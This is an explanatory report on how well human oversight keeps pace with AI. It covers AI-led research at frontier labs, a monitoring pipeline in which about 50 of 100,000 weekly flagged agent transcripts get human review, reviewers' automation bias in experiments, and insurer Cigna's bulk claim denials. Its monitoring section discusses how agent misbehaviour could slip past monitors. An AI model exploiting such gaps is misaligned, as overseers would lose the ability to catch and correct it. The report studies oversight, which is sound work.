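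OpenAI's agents have also replaced some contact between colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This shift saves time, and staff report that agents are very good at these repairs. It may also remove an unplanned check, since a colleague who helps fix an experiment sees how it works and may ask why anyone is running it.

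### Who chooses the next experiment

People at both companies have delegated planning less than any other part of research, so it matters whether they will keep doing it themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. When somebody else sets the goal, Claude often does better than people. In one recurring test, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

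In a longer Anthropic project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while a group of Claude agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

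That human part took few hours but was important. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the full-size models that Anthropic sells. A method could therefore score almost perfectly without fully doing what its users wanted, and somebody had to notice the difference. If people only set the score, they still need to know enough about the work to tell when the score no longer measures what they care about.

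Anthropic also tested smaller choices of direction. It found 129 real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judging model preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64%.

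Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice left room for improvement, and it warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The percentages therefore don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. Suppose researchers take a detour at one decision in 20. If a model wins 64% of those cases but only 30% of the others, it would win about 32% overall. The real figure for the other decisions is unknown because Anthropic did not test them.

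The comparison between models is more informative because each model faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, chance could still move either percentage by about eight points, and the judge was again a Claude model. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic argues that the trend matters even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. People could then spend most of their time setting directions, and each would steer far more work than before. They could plausibly remain in charge of research this way while knowing much less about each piece of it.

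### An outside estimate, with most of the evidence missing

Anthropic and OpenAI produced all of these figures themselves, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on computing, staffing and the performance of its models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees.

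METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. METR measured speed, so its result does not show who chose the direction. But it supports Anthropic's claim that Claude does a substantial part of the work, and it suggests that people have about half as long to understand each gain in capability before the next.

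In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration for the models themselves was about twofold. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and suspects that the fourfold one is somewhat high. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. The eightfold increase still matters most for reviewers, because somebody has to check the extra code whether or not it makes the model better.

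Readers cannot examine much of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is believable for details of how to train a frontier model. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers therefore have to take METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration largely on trust.

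METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

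The public statement may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's management was judging a close case, and the public report did not show readers how close it was.

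### A billion decisions and 50 human reviews

Anthropic also measured who checks its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform alone. One monitoring system examines an agent's action before it takes effect and can block or change it. Another reviews completed work and flags transcripts, the records of what an agent did, for closer examination. Anthropic reported that its monitoring covered all its agents' actions.

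| Stage | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make decisions | Over 1 billion in August, or 225 million a week | |
| The first system blocks an action | 20,000 in August, or 4,500 a week | 0.002% of decisions |
| The second system flags a transcript | 100,000 a week | 0.1% to 0.2% of agent activity |
| A person reviews a transcript | 50 a week | 0.05% of flagged transcripts |

People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The shares are hard to combine because one transcript can contain many decisions. If the 0.1% to 0.2% refers to transcripts, the agents produce 50 million to 100 million a week, and these reviewers see one in every one to two million. Even if all 50 reviews concerned blocked actions, they would cover only about one block in 90.

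Besides these reviews, engineers at Anthropic supervise their own agents and approve the output, at least formally. But an engineer who wants a task finished has less reason to look for problems than a reviewer whose job is to find them.

Anthropic conducts few human reviews partly by choice. If a transcript takes an hour to study, reviewing 50 a week requires little more than one full-time employee. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would require over 400. The obstacle to employing that many is cost, which Chan and colleagues list among the reasons why companies with the capacity for oversight may not use it.

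The arrangement could still work well, because the 50 transcripts are the highest-priority cases and may include nearly all of the serious ones. But they may only be the cases that look most alarming to an AI system, in which case a subtler problem could go unreviewed. The block rate of 0.002%, like the purchasing manager's 1% refusal rate, does not show whether the monitor misses a lot.

One way to find out is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not flag. If people read 3,000 and found no serious misbehaviour, they could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts. With 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow up to 50,000 bad ones. Random reading can therefore rule out common problems but not rare, dangerous ones. For those, a company has to plant known misbehaviour and see whether its monitors catch it.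 박정환 says that outsiders would need two things to verify the monitoring, the rate at which it detects known misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past it.

Anthropic's third measurement is how it allocates computing power, including the share that goes to safety research, which could produce better tools for oversight. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety research received 6% of the computing used for AI research and development and 12% of the computing used for AI-led work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the 6% probably understates the effort. The higher share in AI-led work suggests that agents are not yet shifting the company's computing away from safety, although a single week is limited evidence.

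### Code that its owners have not read

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Staff could in principle read all of it, but some have publicly admitted that they do not.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, described having little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's output. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. At Anthropic, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another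 said that on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

A few quotations cannot show how common this is, and people who post about their work may use AI more than their colleagues do. But these employees have little obvious reason to exaggerate how poorly they understand their projects. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, also described the practice as a stage of development rather than a lapse. He said Anthropic was at a stage where people supervise agents by stepping in only when something seems wrong, and was moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

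Faster coding also gives companies a reason to shorten human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the main constraint on Anthropic's software work. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it in one hour, review rises from a fifth of the total time to two-thirds. Faster writing can then save at most one more hour, so a manager who wants more speed will look for ways to shorten the review.

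Anthropic's solution is to have Claude review code as well, reading each proposed change before it joins the codebase. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so the AI reviewer evidently notices things that people miss. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, which supports using it alongside human reviewers rather than replacing them.

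As further evidence that the code is good, Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on difficult tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if it clearly accomplished the task without needing corrections. Better code would produce this trend, but less careful reading could add to it, because people do not correct mistakes they haven't seen.

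### Whether fewer comments mean less understanding

Companies rarely publish records of their code reviews, but open-source projects do. In these projects, a developer proposes a change, and others can comment on it before somebody accepts it. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, comparing changes in human review with signs that developers were using AI. The projects produced more code over time, but people wrote fewer comments per line. That number was far lower for accounts that run many automated agents.

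The simplest interpretation is that people still approve the code but examine it less closely. Longer code could explain some of the fall in comments per line, because AI systems often write more lines than people do. If a reviewer used to leave ten comments on a 1,000-line change, and an agent now makes the same change in 2,500 lines, the same ten comments come to four per thousand lines, 40% of the old rate. Automated tools may also have fixed the spelling mistakes and untidy formatting that people used to comment on, and a developer may have settled the difficult questions with an agent before anyone else saw the code.

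These explanations don't remove the concern. A reviewer who spends the same effort on two and a half times as many lines understands each line less well and can miss bugs in the extra ones. Bodkin and colleagues themselves conclude that the volume of code is stretching human review.

Counting failures may be a more direct test than counting comments. If a company doubles its output with AI and the share of changes it later reverts, or undoes, does not rise, that is somewhat reassuring, because the share should rise if hurried review lets through a lot of obviously broken code.

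A steady share still means more failures in total. If a company reverts 2% of its changes, it undoes two out of 100 before the doubling and four out of 200 after it. More importantly, somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. People notice within minutes when code crashes a website. But a mistake in a program that filters training data might remove the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, while the program keeps running without errors. At a frontier developer, the fault could then pass into the model itself. Bodkin and colleagues warn that repairing the flaw may require retraining, and that the company may never detect it.

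Developers can therefore understand less of their code while its visible failure rate stays the same, especially if the AI that writes it is improving. That may be acceptable for a shopping website, but it is harder to accept for the code that trains and tests frontier models, because the people who approve a release depend on those tests and on somebody knowing what they measure. Counts of comments and reversions cannot show whether anybody knows this, so Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to ask the responsible staff to explain their work without AI's help.

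## Do people catch AI errors when their approval is required?

Staff at AI developers approve far more AI work than they read closely. Experiments with teachers, doctors and people choosing job candidates show that reviewers also miss many errors in work they do read, sometimes even with the right answer in front of them. Reviewers have done better in hospitals. In one large study, specialists who overruled an AI system were right nearly nine times in ten.

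Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when an insurance reviewer approves a mistaken denial. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the reviewer overlooks a fraud that the software didn't flag. Pilots in flight simulators made both kinds of error long before chatbots existed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55% in simulator studies where the pilots could have checked the facts themselves.

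### Teachers who had the answers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The grade was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting the correct ones. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5 and told the rest that an AI system had.

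A teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they believed the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

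Teachers corrected too little even when a harsh grade came from a colleague, and the AI label made this worse. They left about 46% of the error in place with a colleague's grade and about 53% with an AI's. They had little at stake, since no real student was affected and the reward was a charitable donation of half a euro. But the error was also unusually easy to catch, because they had a checklist that marked the mistakes, which most reviewers of AI output don't get.

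In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explained the difference between harsh and generous grades by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and on average they thought the AI less able than the colleague in both conditions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Employers might well pick such people to supervise AI, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to show that they are worse at it.

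### Job candidates and a biased adviser

A reviewer can also approve a series of decisions that each look reasonable but together amount to discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant did the four-minute task four times, first without AI and then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

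Without AI, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time, close to chance. When the AI recommended only White candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured those about 91% of the time. When the AI had a moderate bias modelled on real language models, it preferred White candidates for high-status jobs in about 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%, so human review removed none of the bias. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them.

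The participants were members of the public, most with little or no hiring experience, and they had no strong reason to reject the AI's choice because the candidates were equally qualified. Nobody could have proved from a single shortlist that the AI was biased, because the bias existed only in the pattern across shortlists. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that in one survey 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. If those reviewers see one vacancy at a time, they may never see such a pattern.

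### Doctors trained to be careful

Professional training and warnings about AI don't reliably prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers planted serious mistakes in some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

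Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to a newsletter by Patel. The flawed advice appeared in only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the cases where it appeared. Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without it.

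An earlier experiment on 223 health professionals compared their decisions with and without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Later trials have found smaller drops in accuracy, but they used different tasks, so the figures do not show that reviewers have improved.

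### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

One cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. Anchoring does not require trust in machines. In the study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers stayed close to the suggested 5 whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, and whether it was too high or too low. A manager who reads an AI's proposed price before forming her own view of a company's value is exposed to the same effect, even if she distrusts the software.

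People also miss errors because it is hard to stay vigilant for something that rarely appears. In a 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistants of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less effort on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. They behaved like Aghion and Tirole's manager, who checks less as her subordinate becomes more reliable.

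Most later experiments measure this effect poorly because participants see so many errors. Every teacher saw a wrong grade, and half of the suggestions to the misled doctors were faulty. Someone reviewing an AI that errs in 2% of cases might see hours of correct output before a mistake. The experiments may therefore understate how often tired reviewers miss errors at work.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one American health system while it introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. As with the Spanish police who used VioGén, the rate alone does not show whether they had learned which flags to trust or had stopped questioning them. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of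 the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

Deference is a judgement that the adviser knows better. The teacher experiment isolates it by varying the AI label while keeping the grade and the student's work the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. AI advice may also make reviewers less willing to admit that they cannot judge a case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

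Deferring to an AI system is often sensible. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time should usually accept the answer of a system that is right 98% of the time, unless she has information the system lacks. The exceptions are hard to recognise, especially when the system sounds equally confident in every case.

People may also accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. The political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this selective adherence, and *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* lists it among the risks of relying on AI in medicine. A reviewer who does this could appear to be checking carefully because she rejects many recommendations, yet approve the errors she would have made herself. The evidence is mixed. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed both recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes and ones that matched them, and their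 measured beliefs about race did not predict whom they chose.

People can treat two kinds of AI advice differently without being biased. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot but in only 84% when it found one. Published tests of such tools suggest that they detect about 88% of clots and correctly clear about 86% of clot-free scans. If 15% of patients had a clot, a "no clot" result would be right about 98% of the time, but a flag would be right only about 53% of the time. A radiologist who knew this would be right to question the flags more.

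### When people overrule the AI and are right

The clearest case for human review comes from a real-world study of more than 32,000 scans, which the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* summarises. Radiologists overrode a licensed AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten, catching hundreds of confirmed blood clots that the AI alone would have missed. On those rounded figures, about 575 overrides were right and 65 were wrong, so review removed about 510 more errors than it added.

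These radiologists were clearly examining the scans, although an override rate of 2% can look like rubber-stamping. As with the purchasing manager's refusals, the figures don't show how many errors the radiologists missed. If the AI and the radiologist both overlooked a clot, the case was counted as agreement and included in the other 98%.

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a smaller study across three hospital centres, had a reference diagnosis for every scan, so errors shared by the AI and radiologists could be counted too. The AI alone made 43 errors (36 false alarms and seven missed clots), radiologists alone made 29 (12 false alarms and 17 missed clots), and radiologists working with the AI made seven. A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first and the person deciding can tell which opinion to believe.

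How often people are right when they disagree with an AI varies with expertise. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared readers in Singapore with an AI system. When they disagreed, consultants were right in about 45% of readings, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. If the human opinion had prevailed in every disagreement, all three groups would have replaced more correct answers than wrong ones, and junior residents would have done the most damage.

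Even experienced doctors' overrides can be hard to judge afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who returned for another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected. In 54% of the second scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. Treatment may have dissolved the clot, or the first diagnosis may have been wrong.

Some AI tools also need much more correction than the one in the 32,000-scan study. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that 52.3% of one product's outputs completely contradicted the radiologists' reports, which served as the standard of truth. A 2% override rate for that product would have been alarming, because reviewers would have been approving most of its errors.

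Large trials that measure the final result, instead of planting errors, give more encouraging evidence about people working with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two human readers, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, so the reduced workload did not seem to cause more missed cancers. The readers may still have accepted some wrong advice from the AI, but its benefits outweighed those errors.

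Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done far better by copying its answers. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues discuss, 227 radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

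Using AI does not always visibly affect decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

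### A thousand cases

Review can reduce errors in one workplace and increase them in another because reviewers correct some wrong outputs but also overturn some right ones. Suppose an AI gets 2% of 1,000 cases wrong, so 20 outputs are wrong and 980 are right. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, leaving ten, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the correct outputs, adding 9.8 errors on average. The company ends up with 19.8 errors, compared with 20 without review.

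The reviewer spent 83 hours checking about 1,000 cases, at five minutes each, and caught ten mistakes. But her mistaken refusals nearly offset those catches, so a colleague who approved everything unread would have produced almost the same number of errors. An audit that counted only her catches or only her mistaken refusals would misjudge her value.

With the same reviewer, the result depends on how good the AI is:

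| AI error rate | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 9.95 | 12.45 |

With a poor AI she removes 41% of the errors. With a very good one she makes the total two and a half times as large, although she is no less careful than before. In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of its errors and she overturns a fraction *f* of its correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors when

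*c × e > f × (1 − e)*.

For this reviewer, the two sides are equal when the AI is wrong in 1.96% of cases. An easier test for yes-or-no decisions is whether more than half of the overrides are right, in which case review reduces errors. The radiologists in the 32,000-scan study easily meet this test. The Singapore readers would not have met it if they had overruled the AI every time they disagreed with it.

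The rates will probably change as AI improves. The reviewer may pay less attention when errors are rarer, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. If she catches only a quarter of the 20 errors in the original example and still overturns 1% of the correct outputs, the company ends up with 24.8 errors. She might also overturn fewer correct outputs as she comes to trust the system, in which case her review would make little difference.

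*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the AI is probably the better of the two more often now.

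Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but in crucial decisions some errors do much more harm than others. Wrongly refusing to release a model delays the developer, while wrongly releasing it could harm many people. If leaving an AI error in place does 20 times as much damage as overturning a correct output, the break-even error rate for the same reviewer falls from about 2% to 0.1%, so her review is worth having even with a very accurate AI. The break-even rate rises when overturning a correct output does more damage, as when a reviewer refuses urgent medical treatment that an AI rightly approved.

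Reviewers can also notice a recurring fault and get it fixed, which prevents errors in cases they never see. The table does not include this benefit, which depends on reviewers understanding the work well enough to explain what went wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the underlying problem in automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. But the operator's skills fade without practice, and she needs more skill during a failure than she did when she ran the process by hand, because the system usually fails when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare events for more than about half an hour at a time.

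She added that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned their skills by running the process manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. A company that automates contract review today can have experienced lawyers approve the results. In 15 years, it may have to appoint people whose only experience is approving automated reviews.

Some evidence suggests that experienced people lose skill after they start working with AI. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% afterward. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

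Experiments on learning are better controlled. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who use AI while learning acquire the skills needed to supervise it. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, 52 software engineers, mostly junior, completed two programming tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the engineers then took a quiz without AI.

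The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had coded by hand scored 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been due to chance. The widest gap was on debugging, finding out why code fails, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The hand-coding group had made more mistakes during the task and probably learned from having to fix them without help.

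Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what they would remember a year later.

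Other experiments found conflicting average effects, but they also found that the effect depended on how people used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance but then lowered their unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who had used the assistant for explanations kept their gains, while those who had used it to generate text lost them when they no longer had access.

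AI therefore doesn't have to make its users less competent, but they appear to learn the least from the uses that save the most effort. Programmers report a similar tradeoff. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made developers more productive but harmed their understanding. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent less time stepping through code to find faults, reviewed fewer of their colleagues' changes and more often lost track of what their code was meant to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, so they had not stopped checking altogether.

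Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier studies. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user must supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's stated plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

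Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the damage to reviewers could make the agent worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, which can include the approvals people give while using an agent. If a tired reviewer approves a flawed action and the developer treats her approval as a sign of quality, the next version of the agent learns to repeat the flaw.

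## What has happened where companies automated decisions but kept a human approver?

Health insurers, a taxi platform and law firms have relied on people to approve what software prepares. In the cases that reached courts and newspapers, those people often had little time, little information or little reason to refuse. In data on AI agents, which come from far more users, programmers approve nearly every action an agent asks to take but are much more selective about its plans.

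The company cases are a biased sample. A patient who gets an unfair refusal may sue or call a reporter, but a reviewer who corrects a mistake rarely makes the news. The cases can therefore show how human approval fails, but not how often. Two of them are also unfinished lawsuits. When an American judge refuses to dismiss a claim, that means only that the company may have broken the law if the allegations are true.

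### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company keeps a list of the illnesses for which it accepts each test or treatment. Software compares incoming claims with the list, approves those that match and sends the others to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The doctor then signs the denials.

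In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors using Cigna's automated system signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

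Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient. Cigna disputed this in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both parties' positions. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. ProPublica's figures count denials, so they don't show how often a doctor refused to sign one.

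A quick look may be enough when the rule is simple. If a policy covers a test for three illnesses and the claim lists none of them, a doctor can confirm the mismatch in seconds, but she can't tell in that time whether the patient needed the test anyway. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. Lack of time may explain that refusal, but when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case individually and upheld it. The reason given was that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

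Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials were never reviewed again. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the denials were correct, especially when the bill is a few hundred dollars and an appeal takes months.

The people who wrote the list had much more control than the doctors who signed the denials. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve damage test it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that the change would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Managers made this crucial decision deliberately, knowing the likely consequences, so the case is a poor example of a machine taking power from a company's leaders.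 The software mattered because it made their decision cheap to carry out. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said that reviewing a small claim by hand could cost more than paying it.

PxDx is also much simpler than current AI. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A company that replaced the list with a language model could judge far more kinds of claim this way, and its doctors would find the reasons for each denial harder to check.

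Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed half of the original plaintiffs from the case. The others could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties to members or competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let these claims proceed in light of Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

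The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to spend until March 2027 arguing over whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone whose claims PxDx denied, and the court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. When they filed this, the court had not ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. Maryland's insurance regulator, responding to a reporter's description, told ProPublica that if doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law.

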